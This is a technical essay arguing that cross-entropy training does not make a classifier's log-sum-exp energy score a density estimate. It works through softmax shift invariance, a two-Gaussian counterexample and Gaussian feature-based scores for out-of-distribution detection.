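# Why cross-entropy training does not make a classifier's log-sum-exp energy a density

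## Logits, the energy score and the claim that it follows input density

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Such a network must pick a class from its list for every input, so one trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses will classify a brain scan as one of the three animals, sometimes with high confidence. Researchers therefore look for a second number, computed from the same network, that can be used to detect inputs unlike the training data. A popular choice is the energy score. The usual explanation of why it works is that it follows the probability density of the inputs, so that high energy marks regions where training data are sparse.

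### Logits, softmax and the energy score

For an input x, a classifier with K classes outputs K real numbers, f_1(x) to f_K(x), one per class. These are the logits. They can be negative and they need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all K exponentials:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / (exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

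Suppose the three-animal network returns logits of 5 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1, so the softmax probabilities are about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007.

The logarithm of the sum in the denominator is the log-sum-exp of the logits, L(x). In the example, L = log 152.1 = 5.02. Log-sum-exp behaves like a smoothed maximum, always exceeding the largest logit by at most log K, which is 1.10 for three classes. The energy score is its negative, E(x) = −L(x), so the cat picture has an energy of −5.02. Practitioners read low energy as "familiar" and high energy as "unfamiliar". Some papers call the score the free energy, after the corresponding quantity in physics, and include a temperature T that divides the logits. With T = 1, their formulas match those given here.

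Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average cross-entropy loss. For one example, this loss is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the true class y. Since the logarithm of p_y(x) is f_y(x) − L(x), the loss equals L(x) − f_y(x). The loss is 0.02 if the picture shows a cat and 4.02 if it shows a dog. Because the log-sum-exp L(x) is a term in the loss, it is natural to suppose that training gives it a meaning.

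### Densities and energy-based models

The density of the training distribution at x is the probability per unit volume that the source of the training data produces an input near x. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point with 3,072 coordinates, and the density is a function on the space of all such points that is high around pictures the source produces often. A known density function would be an obvious tool for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

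An energy-based model is one way of writing a density down. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the standard definition:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all inputs

The partition function Z makes the total probability equal 1. Any function E gives a density in this way, provided Z is finite. On the real line, E(x) = x²/2 has Z ≈ 2.51 and gives the standard bell curve. The constant function E(x) = 0 has an infinite Z on the real line, so it gives no density there, but on the interval from 0 to 1 it gives the uniform density.

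Nobody can compute Z for images, but many uses do not need it. The ratio of the densities at two inputs depends only on the difference between their energies. An unknown constant in the energy also does not affect the density if it is the same for every input, because it scales exp(−E(x)) and Z by the same factor.

The definition extends to pairs of an input x and a label y. Dai and Du stress that one energy E(x,y) can yield two models, depending on what one divides by. Dividing by a single Z, taken over all inputs and labels, gives a joint density p(x,y). The conditional probability p(y|x) comes from dividing by Z(x), which sums over the labels for one input and may differ between inputs.

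On their account, an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy is a conditional model. Its energy is E(x,y) = −f_y(x), and its Z(x) is a sum of only K terms, so a computer can evaluate it exactly. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) likewise derives softmax from an energy over inputs and labels, by choosing the label probabilities with the greatest entropy, or uncertainty. In the conditional model, the denominator of softmax is Z(x), the normaliser that makes the K probabilities add up to 1, so L(x) is log Z(x).

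### Reading a density out of the logits

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed to put the same logits into the joint model instead. They set

p(x,y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

with one Z for all inputs and labels. Summing over the labels gives the density of the input alone. The sum of the exponentials is exp(L(x)), so

p(x) = exp(L(x)) / Z, and log p(x) = L(x) − log Z = −E(x) − log Z

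On this reading, the log-sum-exp L is not only a normaliser but also the logarithm of the density p(x), up to a constant. Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the softmax probabilities, so the classifier's predictions don't change. The density at an input with L = 3.02 would be e² ≈ 7.4 times lower than at the cat picture with L = 5.02.

The derivation is correct, but so short that it is easy to miss how little it assumes. None of its steps depends on training, so if Z is finite, it also gives a density for an untrained network with random weights. Grathwohl and colleagues are careful to say only that log-sum-exp can be "re-used to define" an energy. The algebra shows that the network defines a density, but it cannot show whether that density resembles the density of the training data.

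In a typical classifier, adding the same number to all the logits of an input does not change the predicted class probabilities, but it does change log p(x) when the logits are also used to define a joint distribution over inputs and labels. Grathwohl and colleagues describe their method as "making use of the extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits". To use it, they train on the likelihood of the inputs as well as the cross-entropy.

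### The claim for classifiers trained on labels alone

The energy score is popular because of its use in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of flagging inputs from outside the training distribution. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines an OOD input as one whose true label is none of the trained classes, and most tests use this definition. A detector needs a score that is higher for familiar inputs, and a threshold below which it rejects an input.

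Researchers evaluate such scores with two metrics. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn familiar input scores higher than a randomly drawn OOD one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through, so lower is better.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, omits the second training term in its basic method. The method computes the energy score from the logits of a classifier already trained on labels alone. In the paper's tests, this score separated familiar from OOD images better than the top softmax probability did. According to the abstract, the reason is that energy scores are "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs", while softmax confidence scores are not.

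The argument for that contrast takes two lines, which *Energy-based Domain-Adaptive Segmentation with Depth Guidance* (2024) reproduces. The logarithm of the top softmax probability is the largest logit minus L(x). Replace L(x) by log p(x) + log Z, and the result is

−log p(x) + (largest logit) − log Z

The argument is that softmax confidence cannot be in step with density because the largest logit varies between inputs, whereas the energy is "well-aligned with density p(x)". The first line of the derivation is algebra. The second assumes the joint reading, and from there on p(x) is taken to be the density of real inputs. If the network's own density differs from that of the data, softmax confidence is still a poor guide to the data's density, but the energy score may be one too, which undermines the contrast.

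In the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer repeated the claim that the score is well aligned with density and accepted the relation for any fixed network, with doubts only about comparing a network before and after fine-tuning. Another asked for a more formal statement of the key observation or a synthetic experiment to validate it. A third pointed out that the log p(x) of Grathwohl and colleagues is the energy score shifted by a constant, and asked why it had detected OOD inputs much less well.

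Later papers mostly treat the relation as background. Wu and colleagues reason that log Z is the same for every input, so one can drop it and use the energy of an already trained classifier as a surrogate for −log p(x). *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the formula for the score and infers from it that energy is "directly related to the probability of the input sample". Outside detection, Gholami, Akbari and colleagues (2023) use energy in *ETran* to choose which of several pre-trained networks to adapt to a new dataset, on the ground that log Z is constant. However, log Z is constant across the inputs of a single network and may differ between the networks being ranked.

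Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) make the claim explicitly in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*. They work on conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate classes with a guaranteed chance of containing the true one, and they use the energy score to make the set small for easy inputs and large for hard ones. In their opening example, a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, gave two test images nearly the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.998. It classified the first correctly but ranked the true class of the second 27th. The negative energies, which are the values of L, were much further apart, at 32.49 and 14.08.

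So L(x) can carry information that softmax confidence lacks. The example does not test the much stronger density reading, under which a gap of 18.41 at temperature 1 means that the data are about a hundred million times denser at the first image than at the second.

As theoretical support, the same paper offers a proposition that free energy is linearly proportional to the negative log-likelihood of the "model-implied data density". This is true by construction, because Akhavan Attar and colleagues define that density from the free energy. But they also write that typical inputs, those from high-density regions of the data distribution, receive low energy, citing the 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues. This claim follows from the proposition only with the further premise that the density implied by the network matches the density of the data.

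Burapacheep and Li (2024) do not accept this claim. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, they begin by observing that a classifier learns the probability of a class given an input and does not explicitly estimate the likelihood of the input. They write that the scores others have derived from classifiers are "often heuristic-driven and cannot be rigorously interpreted as likelihood". Li also co-wrote the 2020 paper.

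### When training fixes a quantity

Statisticians call a quantity identified if the training objective and the data distribution together determine its value, so that it is the same in every perfect solution.

If the rooms of a house have floors at different, unknown levels, measuring each lamp and shelf from its own room's floor is enough to work out how far the kitchen lamp is above the kitchen shelf, but not whether it is higher above sea level than the bedroom lamp. More precise measurements of the same heights would not help. If all the rooms shared one floor level, not knowing it would do no harm, because it would raise every lamp and shelf by the same amount. The constant log Z in log p(x) = L(x) − log Z is harmless for the same reason, since it shifts log p(x) equally for every x.

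A classifier's softmax probabilities depend on the differences between the K logits of a single input, whereas the density claim compares L(x) between inputs. The question is therefore whether training on labels determines L(x). If it does, all networks that reach the lowest possible cross-entropy with unlimited labelled data must have the same L(x), up to one constant shared by all inputs.

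## The argument from softmax invariance, premise by premise

Training on labels does not determine L(x). The argument for this has four steps.

1. Adding the same number c(x) to all K logits of an input x leaves every softmax probability p_k(x) unchanged.
2. Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities.
3. Adding c(x) to all the logits turns L(x) into L(x) + c(x).
4. So for any positive density q, choosing c(x) = log q(x) − L(x) gives a classifier with the same loss and the same accuracy, whose log-sum-exp equals log q(x).

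The first premise is that adding c(x) to every logit f_k(x) leaves the softmax output unchanged. Since exp(f_k(x) + c(x)) = exp(c(x)) exp(f_k(x)), the factor exp(c(x)) appears in the numerator of softmax and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The added number must be the same for all classes, but it can differ between inputs because softmax is computed separately for each input. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) therefore let c(x) be any function of the input in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications*.

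The second premise follows from the definition of the loss as −log p_y(x), where y is the true class. Averaging this loss over a training set adds no other dependence on the logits. The shift also leaves accuracy unchanged, since the largest logit remains the largest. The third premise holds because exp(c(x)) factors out of the sum of exponentials, so taking the logarithm adds c(x) to the original log-sum-exp.

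The fourth step applies the joint reading, in which the network's density is exp(L(x))/Z, to the shifted network. After the shift, exp(L(x)) is q(x), which integrates to 1, so Z = 1 and the network's density is q. Nothing restricts the choice of q, so it could be the true density of the training photographs, the density of brain scans, or a bell curve centred on a plain grey square. All of these networks would classify cats, dogs and horses identically.

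Burapacheep and Li prove a version of this in their paper's appendix. They start from logits that give the correct density and multiply the numerator and denominator of the softmax by an arbitrary positive function φ(x). This leaves the class probabilities unchanged but changes the energy to −log[p(x)φ(x)], which no longer matches −log p(x).

The argument applies at any level of loss, so it also covers perfect solutions, whose values of L(x) can differ as widely as any two densities can. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves the converse of the first premise, that a common shift is the only change to the logits that leaves softmax unchanged. So wherever the class probabilities are fixed and positive, the K − 1 differences between the logits are also fixed, leaving one free number per input. Because L(x) = f_k(x) − log p_k(x) for every class k, L(x) is exactly as free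 as a single logit.

The same freedom affects attempts to explain a classifier's decisions. A common method computes how strongly each pixel affects the logit of the chosen class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change these pixel effects arbitrarily without changing the loss at any input. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

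### One constant for all inputs, or one for each

Adding 3 to every logit of every input would not change the density, because Z absorbs a constant that all inputs share. A detector's threshold would have to move by 3, but the inputs would stay in the same order, so AUROC and FPR95 would not change.

A per-input shift can change the order of the inputs' energies. Suppose the three-animal network returns logits of 5, 1 and 0 for picture A and 2, 1 and 0 for picture B. Subtracting 4 from all of A's logits and adding 1 to all of B's reverses that order.

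| Picture | Logits | Softmax probabilities | L(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 5, 1, 0 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 5.02 |
| B, original | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 2.41 |
| A, shifted by −4 | 1, −3, −4 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | 1.02 |
| B, shifted by +1 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 3.41 |

If both pictures show cats, the loss is 0.02 on A and 0.41 on B with either the original or the shifted logits. If the log-sum-exp energy defined a density, the data would be about 14 times denser at A than at B under the original logits, but about 11 times denser at B than at A under the shifted ones.

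Any gap L(A) − L(B) reverses once c(B) − c(A) exceeds it. If the shifts can be chosen freely, two networks could therefore assign the same class probabilities to every image in a given set of familiar and OOD images, yet one could have an AUROC of 1 on that set and the other an AUROC of 0.

The example is also evidence against a weaker reading of the score, as a measure of the network's certainty. Akhavan Attar and colleagues write that low free energy indicates high certainty about at least one class, and that high free energy indicates uncertainty across all classes. After the shift, B has the lower energy of the two pictures (−3.41 against −1.02), but the network is less certain about B.

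The energy score and softmax confidence also differ only by a shift of this sort. If you subtract each input's largest logit from all its logits, the energy becomes the logarithm of the top softmax probability. Liu and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, regard softmax confidence as a good score made worse by the shift. But the network with shifted logits has the same cross-entropy loss as the original, so the loss is no reason to regard the unshifted logits as the right ones. Software often subtracts the largest logit to prevent overflow when taking exponentials.

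Their own example shows how much depends on this. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave a CIFAR-10 image a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an image of a house number a confidence of 0.99. The values of L were 11.19 and 7.11, so the energy score put the two in the right order. If the largest logit for each image is subtracted from all of that image's logits, L becomes minus the logarithm of the confidence. This is about 0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.01 for the house number, so the order is now wrong. The shifted network's energy score ranks the inputs it is least confident about as the most familiar.

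The per-input shift can vary between inputs, unlike log Z, the harmless constant in the joint reading. An ordinary classifier's logits match those of the joint model only if something forces the shift to be the same for every input, as Sustek and colleagues observe, and standard training includes no such requirement.

### Does the loss push down the energy of training data?

Liu and colleagues rely on the algebra of the joint reading, but they also argue that training with cross-entropy "will push down energy" for inputs from the training distribution. If so, L(x) would end up high where the data are, even if the loss does not require this in principle.

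Their argument starts from the label energies, E(x,y) = −f_y(x). Training lowers the energy of the true label and raises those of the other labels. The energy score E(x) is a smooth approximation of the lowest label energy, and they take the true label to dominate it. They conclude that the loss lowers E(x) overall.

The first half of the argument is standard. In his lecture slides, LeCun (2006) describes the same loss as lowering the energy of the correct answer and raising the energies of all answers in proportion to their probability. The second half concerns the sum of these changes.

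Suppose a table stores separate logits for every input, so that a training step can change one input's logits directly. The gradient of the loss is p_y − 1 for the true class and p_k for every other class. These components sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so a step raises the true class's logit by the same amount that it lowers the others in total, and the average of the logits doesn't change. *The Z-loss* (2016) notes the zero sum and interprets it as competition between the logits. *Distillation with Errors* (2026) proves it for any loss that depends on the logits only through softmax, including losses that train one network to imitate another's probabilities.

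*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) computes the second derivatives and shows that the loss also has no curvature in the direction of a common shift. The loss is completely flat along that line, so using curvature as well as slope would not help an optimiser select one shift over another.

How does L(x) change in such a step? With a small step size s, the true logit rises by s(1 − p_y) and each of the others falls by s·p_k. A small change in logit k changes L by p_k times as much. Adding up these contributions gives, to first order,

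change in L(x) = s · (p_y − Σ p_k²)

where the sum runs over all K classes. Take two classes, with the first one true.

- At p = (0.6, 0.4), the sum of squares is 0.52, so L changes by +0.08s and the energy falls.
- At p = (0.2, 0.8), the sum of squares is 0.68, so L changes by −0.48s and the energy rises.
- At uniform probabilities, with any number of classes, p_y and the sum of squares both equal 1/K, so L does not change to first order.

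For two classes, the bracket simplifies to (1 − p_y)(2p_y − 1), which is positive exactly when the true class has a probability between 1/2 and 1. With more classes, L rises whenever the true class is the most probable one, unless all the probabilities are equal or one of them is 1. So the reply is right about inputs that the network has begun to fit, which make up most of the training set late in training. It is wrong about inputs that the network currently misclassifies with confidence, because a wrong label dominates their energy score and the loss raises that label's energy.

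One can say more exactly where the rise comes from. Write m(x) for the mean logit, the average of the K logits of x. Averaging log p_k(x) = f_k(x) − L(x) over the classes and rearranging gives

L(x) = m(x) + (average over the classes of −log p_k(x))

The second term depends only on the softmax probabilities. It has its minimum, log K, when they are uniform and grows as they become less even. The steps in the table do not change m(x), the part of the energy that softmax confidence lacks, so they can change L(x) only by changing the class probabilities. With two classes and a mean logit of 0, going from p = (0.5, 0.5) to p = (0.99, 0.01) raises L from 0.69 to 2.31. With the mean logit fixed at 0, both values can be calculated from the softmax probabilities.

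The density of the data does affect how often an input gets a step. In the table, a common input with an unambiguous label would get more steps than a rare one, and would have a higher L(x) at any given stage of training if both started from equal logits. But its softmax confidence would also be higher, for the same reason. Where labels are ambiguous, the steps cancel on average once the softmax probabilities match the true ones, and L(x) then stops rising, however common the input is.

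The reply includes no comparison with inputs outside the data. The push and pull that LeCun describes is between labels for a single picture, such as cat against dog and horse. A density also has to compare different pictures, because its total is fixed at 1 and it can rise in one place only by falling in another. An objective that fits a density therefore needs a term that raises the energy elsewhere, and cross-entropy has no such term. If the training distribution never produces brain scans, they contribute nothing to the expected loss, so the loss doesn't constrain their energy or their class probabilities.

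Inputs to a real network also share weights, so a training step on one picture changes the logits of all the others. If training raised the last layer's biases (the constants it adds to the logits) by 10 for every class, the energy of every training picture would fall by 10, as a "push down" requires, but so would the energy of every brain scan. Low energy on the training data helps a detector only to the extent that other inputs have higher energy.

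Later papers have nonetheless repeated the claim, sometimes alongside the fact that undermines it. In *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) infer from the loss formula that energy falls during training. In the next section, they prove that a "logit shift" leaves the classification unchanged but can move the energy without bound in either direction.

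### Can a real network express the shift?

The fourth step requires a classifier whose logits are shifted by log q(x) − L(x), but an actual network has a fixed architecture and can compute only some functions of its input. If it cannot compute the required shift, the alternative solution does not exist for that network, and one might hope that the architecture determines what the loss leaves undetermined.

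The last layer alone allows a large family of shifts. It takes the feature vector h(x) that the earlier layers compute and forms each logit as a weighted sum of that vector's entries, with one weight vector per class. Adding the same vector v to every class's weights shifts all the logits of x by v·h(x). Lee and Kondor (2026) make this observation in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a study of what two networks with the same outputs must have in common internally.

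Two features are enough to produce the shifts in the table above. Let the feature vector be (2, 0) for picture A and (0, 1) for picture B, and let the class weights be (2.5, 2) for cat, (0.5, 1) for dog and (0, 0) for horse. These values give the original logits. Adding v = (−2, 1) to all three weight vectors shifts A's logits by −4 and B's by +1. The architecture, features and class probabilities stay the same, but the energy score now ranks the two pictures in the opposite order.

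The same trick can reverse the order of L for any two inputs whose feature vectors differ, since v can point from one feature vector to the other and be as long as necessary. If the feature vectors of several inputs are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), we can choose v to give those inputs any values of L. A network with 2,048 features can have up to 2,048 such inputs at once.

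Lee and Kondor show that, under mild conditions, two bias-free last layers with the same number of features and the same softmax probabilities can differ only by an invertible linear change of the features and one vector added to all the class weights. If the features of such a network are fixed, L(x) can change only by a linear function of them, which rules out most densities q. The objection therefore refutes the claim that every network can represent every density. But identification still fails, because it requires all perfect solutions to agree on L(x) up to one constant, and they can still differ by a linear function of the features.

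With a flexible enough network, even this limit disappears. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) analyses the variant of the energy method that uses OOD images to add a second loss on the energy itself. It proves that the optimal logits minimise both losses at once, giving the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier and the energy that minimises the second loss. There is no trade-off because cross-entropy does not itself favour any particular energy.

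Lerma and Lucas (2023) built a network with shifted logits, for a different purpose, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They took VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and added one connection. The last pooling layer holds activations for a coarse grid of positions in the image. They summed the activations at the top-left position over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result, t, to every logit. Because t is the same for every class, the softmax outputs match the original network's for every image.

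Their target was Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heatmap of the image regions that matter most to a class's score. For a photograph with a football, the heatmap computed from the original network's logits lay on the ball. In the altered network it moved to the upper left corner, and it stayed there when they asked for the class "maze" instead. Heatmaps computed from the softmax outputs were the same for both networks.

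Lerma and Lucas did not compute energy scores, but by the third premise, L(x) would rise by t(x). The activations in question cannot be negative, so the energy cannot rise, and it would fall most for images with strong features in the top-left corner. A detector based on the altered network would rate an image as more familiar because of those features. The network's predictions, accuracy and loss would not change, so nobody could use them to detect this effect.

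### Does training pick one solution anyway?

The optimiser starts from particular weights, follows the gradient and stops at one of the solutions with equal loss, so a trained network has a single energy function. Defenders of the energy score can accept the argument so far and still hold that this function happens to follow the density.

The altered VGG19 is also a problem for this defence. The loss does not depend on t, so no error signal flows back through the added connection. Lerma and Lucas point out that training the altered network from the same initial weights would give the same final weights as training the original. Two networks can thus go through identical training and end with different energies, because the energy depends on the architecture as well as the training procedure.

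Nobody would add such a connection to a detector, so a defender could limit the claim to networks of the usual design. In these, the starting weights, the optimiser and penalties on large weights all influence which solution training reaches. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025), for instance, derives that idealised training with cross-entropy conserves the sum of the class weight vectors, so part of the final mean logit comes from the random starting point. None of these influences is defined in terms of the input density, but they might still produce an L(x) that rises and falls with it. The invariance argument cannot exclude this, since log q(x), where q is the true density, is one of the solutions of equal loss. The claim is then a conjecture about how particular networks behave, so it needs support from measurements and cannot rest on a derivation.

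*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) provides some evidence on what the free part of the logits follows in practice. Teterwak and his co-authors trained a second network to reconstruct images from a classifier's logits, then added a constant to all the logits of an image and looked at how the reconstruction changed. With a classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations, the shift mainly altered contrast and sharpness, and a separate test linked it to brightness. The effect was weaker in an ordinary classifier. They note that there is "no training pressure" towards any such pattern, so it must come from a bias of the training procedure. The free part is therefore not random noise, but contrast and brightness are not density, since a blurred or dark photograph may be common.

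Yang and colleagues give some indication of how much these shifts matter to a detector. They classify nodes in graphs, such as networks of users or of papers that cite each other. The method they improve on, GNNSafe, averages each node's energy with those of its neighbours, so an extreme value at one node distorts its neighbours' scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes their method as a remedy for energy's sensitivity to a constant added to a node's logits. One penalty keeps the length of the logit vector similar across nodes, and another keeps the sum of the logits similar, which amounts to keeping the mean logit similar.

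On data from the streaming platform Twitch, FPR95 was 47.0% with both penalties and 63.5% without the one on the sum. On a set of research papers, the difference was smaller, 84.3% against 85.4%. Used alone on the Twitch data, the penalty on the sum gave 85.2%, worse than the 76.2% of unmodified GNNSafe. Yang and colleagues conclude that the unbounded size of the energy is the root problem and that logit shifts are the more immediate one. Their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training leaves the mean logit at a value that reflects the density. If it did, forcing the mean logit towards the same value at every node should have made detection worse, but adding this penalty to the other one improved it.

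## A Gaussian example with perfect class probabilities and the wrong density

The invariance argument shows that a classifier with perfect class probabilities can have the wrong energy, but not that an ordinary classifier would. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe a simple case where an ordinary classifier does. The data come from Gaussian distributions, so we can write down the true density and compare it with the classifier's energy.

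### Two bell curves on a line

Each input is a single real number x. A fair coin picks one of two classes, and x then comes from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 2 for the right-hand class and on −2 for the left-hand class. The density of the inputs is

p(x) = [exp(−(x − 2)²/2) + exp(−(x + 2)²/2)] / (2√(2π))

The probability of the right-hand class at x is the first exponential's share of the sum. Expanding the squares turns the two exponents into −x²/2 + 2x − 2 and −x²/2 − 2x − 2. Both contain −x²/2, which therefore cancels from the share, and what remains is the softmax of two linear logits:

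f_1(x) = 2x − 2 and f_2(x) = −2x − 2

A single-layer network can produce these, with weights 2 and −2 and a bias of −2 for each class. Its class probabilities are exactly right at every x, so no classifier can have a lower expected cross-entropy.

The log-sum-exp of these logits lacks the term that cancelled. Putting it back gives

log p(x) = L(x) − x²/2 − 1.612

where 1.612 is log 2 plus half the logarithm of 2π. The constant is harmless, but x²/2 differs between inputs.

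| x | Probability of the right-hand class | L(x) | log p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.31 | −2.92 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 2.00 | −1.61 |
| 6 | 1.0000 | 10.00 | −9.61 |

L is lower at the point between the classes than at a class centre, and so is the density. But L is far higher at x = 6 than at the centre x = 2, although the density at 6 is about 3,000 times lower. If L were a log-density, the data would be about 3,000 times denser at 6 than at 2.

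L rises by about 2 per unit as x moves away from 0 in either direction. The integral of exp(L(x)) over the real line is therefore infinite, and the joint reading of the logits gives no density. If we allow only inputs between −10 and 10, Z is finite, but the network's density is highest at the two ends, where there are almost no data.

A detector based on this energy would be nearly useless against distant inputs. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the data, it rejects inputs between about −0.43 and 0.43 and accepts everything else, including x = 1,000. A detector based on the true density, with its threshold set the same way, accepts only inputs between about −3.64 and 3.64. For OOD inputs near x = 10, the energy detector would have an FPR95 of 100% and an AUROC close to 0.

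Morteza and Li criticise softmax confidence for giving high scores above 4 and below −4, where data are rare. In this example the energy score has the same fault. Softmax confidence and L both increase with distance from 0, so apart from rounding they rank all inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any test set. The example therefore lacks the contrast that Liu and colleagues drew in 2020, in which energy is aligned with density and softmax confidence is not.

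The classifier in the example is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the actual class frequencies, yet its energy is lower at x = 6 (−10) than at a class centre (−2). By contrast, one reason that *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives for using the energy score is that a well-calibrated classifier has lower energy on familiar inputs than on OOD ones.

Other logits give the right density with the same class probabilities. Take

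f_1(x) = −(x − 2)²/2 and f_2(x) = −(x + 2)²/2

These are the linear logits with x²/2 subtracted from both, which is a per-input shift. L is now −1.31, 0.00 and −8.00 at the three points in the table. All three values exceed log p(x) by 1.612, so this energy does follow the density.

A single layer that receives only x cannot express the quadratic version, because it can only shift the logits by a linear function of x. If the layer also receives x², it can give x² a weight of −1/2 in both classes and obtain the right density. But a weight of 0 or +1/2 in both classes gives the same loss on every example, so the loss does not favor −1/2.

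### The base measure

Morteza and Li state the counterexample for any number of Gaussian classes that share one covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances that describes a bell curve's shape in several dimensions. It extends further, to classes whose densities have the form

p(x|k) = g(x) · exp(w_k·h(x) − A_k)

Statisticians call this an exponential family. h(x) is a feature vector, w_k is the weight vector for class k, and A_k is the number that makes class k's density integrate to 1. All classes share the base measure g(x). In the example, h(x) is x itself, the weights are 2 and −2, both A_k equal 2, and g is the standard normal density.

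Let π_k be the proportion of the data that belongs to class k. Adding up the classes gives

p(x) = g(x) · Σ exp(w_k·h(x) + log π_k − A_k)

The exponent has the form of a logit from a network's last layer, with weights w_k and bias log π_k − A_k. The factor g(x) cancels from the class probabilities, so a classifier with these logits is perfect, and

L(x) = log p(x) − log g(x)

Adding the same number to all the biases adds a constant to the right-hand side. The energy therefore measures the data's density relative to g, and the class probabilities contain no information about g.

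The data density is 0.14 times the standard normal density at x = 0, 3.7 times at x = 2 and about 11,000 times at x = 6. L ranks these ratios correctly. The ratio is largest at x = 6 because, although the data density is very low there, the standard normal density is much lower.

We can also keep the classifier and change the data. We replace the bell curve g with a function that is constant between −10 and 10 and zero elsewhere. The two class densities are now proportional to exp(2x) and exp(−2x) on that interval, so most inputs lie near its ends. The class probabilities at every x in the interval are unchanged, so the linear logits are still perfect. But the data are now about 3,000 times denser at 6 than at 2, whereas with the bell curves they were about 3,000 times less dense. The same weights are optimal for both sources, but the network's energy can follow only one of the two densities.

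The energy is right for the second source because g is constant over the inputs that can occur. If a real classifier met this condition, and its weights were those of the family, its energy would be enough to recover the density. The condition is demanding because it requires each class's log-density to equal that class's logit plus a constant, so two photographs with the same feature vector must be equally common, however different they look. A network that separates cats, dogs and horses need not encode lighting or background when they don't help distinguish the classes, yet both affect how common a photograph is. Whether the condition holds also depends on the coordinates, since a base measure that is constant in one set is generally not constant in another.

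Adding the logarithm of g to the features, as with x² in the example, always makes g constant but does not help, because the new feature needs the same weight in every class and the labels do not determine a shared weight.

*ConjNorm* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) builds an OOD score on exponential families, and the same term appears there. The paper writes the density of a feature vector within a class as exp(−d − g), where d is a distance to the class mean and g does not depend on the class. It then treats g as a constant. This is correct for Gaussians with a fixed covariance, since d already contains the squared term that the linear logits lack. For other families g can vary with the feature vector, in which case dropping it changes the density.

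Peng and colleagues also state that, for the energy score to match the density, the integral of exp(f_k) must be the same for every class. The example's two linear logits meet this condition between −10 and 10 by symmetry, but the energy still ranks 6 above 2 when the data come from Gaussians. The condition makes the energy match only the density that the network implies.

### Fitting Gaussians to the features

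Morteza and Li estimate the missing term. Their score, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), uses an already trained classifier as follows.

1. Run the training images through the network and record the feature vector h(x) of each.
2. Compute the mean feature vector u_k of each class, and one covariance matrix for the spread of the features around their class means.
3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from h(x) to each u_k. This is a squared distance that counts a deviation for less in directions where the features normally vary a lot.
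4. Multiply each squared distance by −1/2 and take the log-sum-exp over the classes.

The products from step 4 correspond to the quadratic logits in the example. If the classes are equally common and their features follow Gaussians with a shared covariance, GEM equals the log-density of the features plus a constant. Morteza and Li prove this, along with a version for classes of unequal size that weights the terms of the sum.

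In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed an older score that uses only the distance to the nearest class mean. Morteza and Li show that this score does not match the density exactly. But the log-sum-exp differs from its largest term by at most log K, so the two scores should perform similarly.

They tested GEM on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using six sets of OOD images. They took the figures for the other scores from the 2020 energy paper, which used the same networks. The table gives averages over the six sets, in percent.

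| Score | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 51.04 | 90.90 | 80.41 | 75.53 |
| Energy | 33.01 | 91.88 | 73.60 | 79.56 |
| Nearest Mahalanobis distance | 36.96 | 93.24 | 57.01 | 82.70 |
| GEM | 37.21 | 93.23 | 57.03 | 82.67 |

These are older results from networks that are small by current standards. GEM was clearly better than the energy score on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, GEM had the better AUROC but accepted more OOD images at the 95% threshold. Using the exact log-sum-exp gave no visible gain over using the nearest distance.

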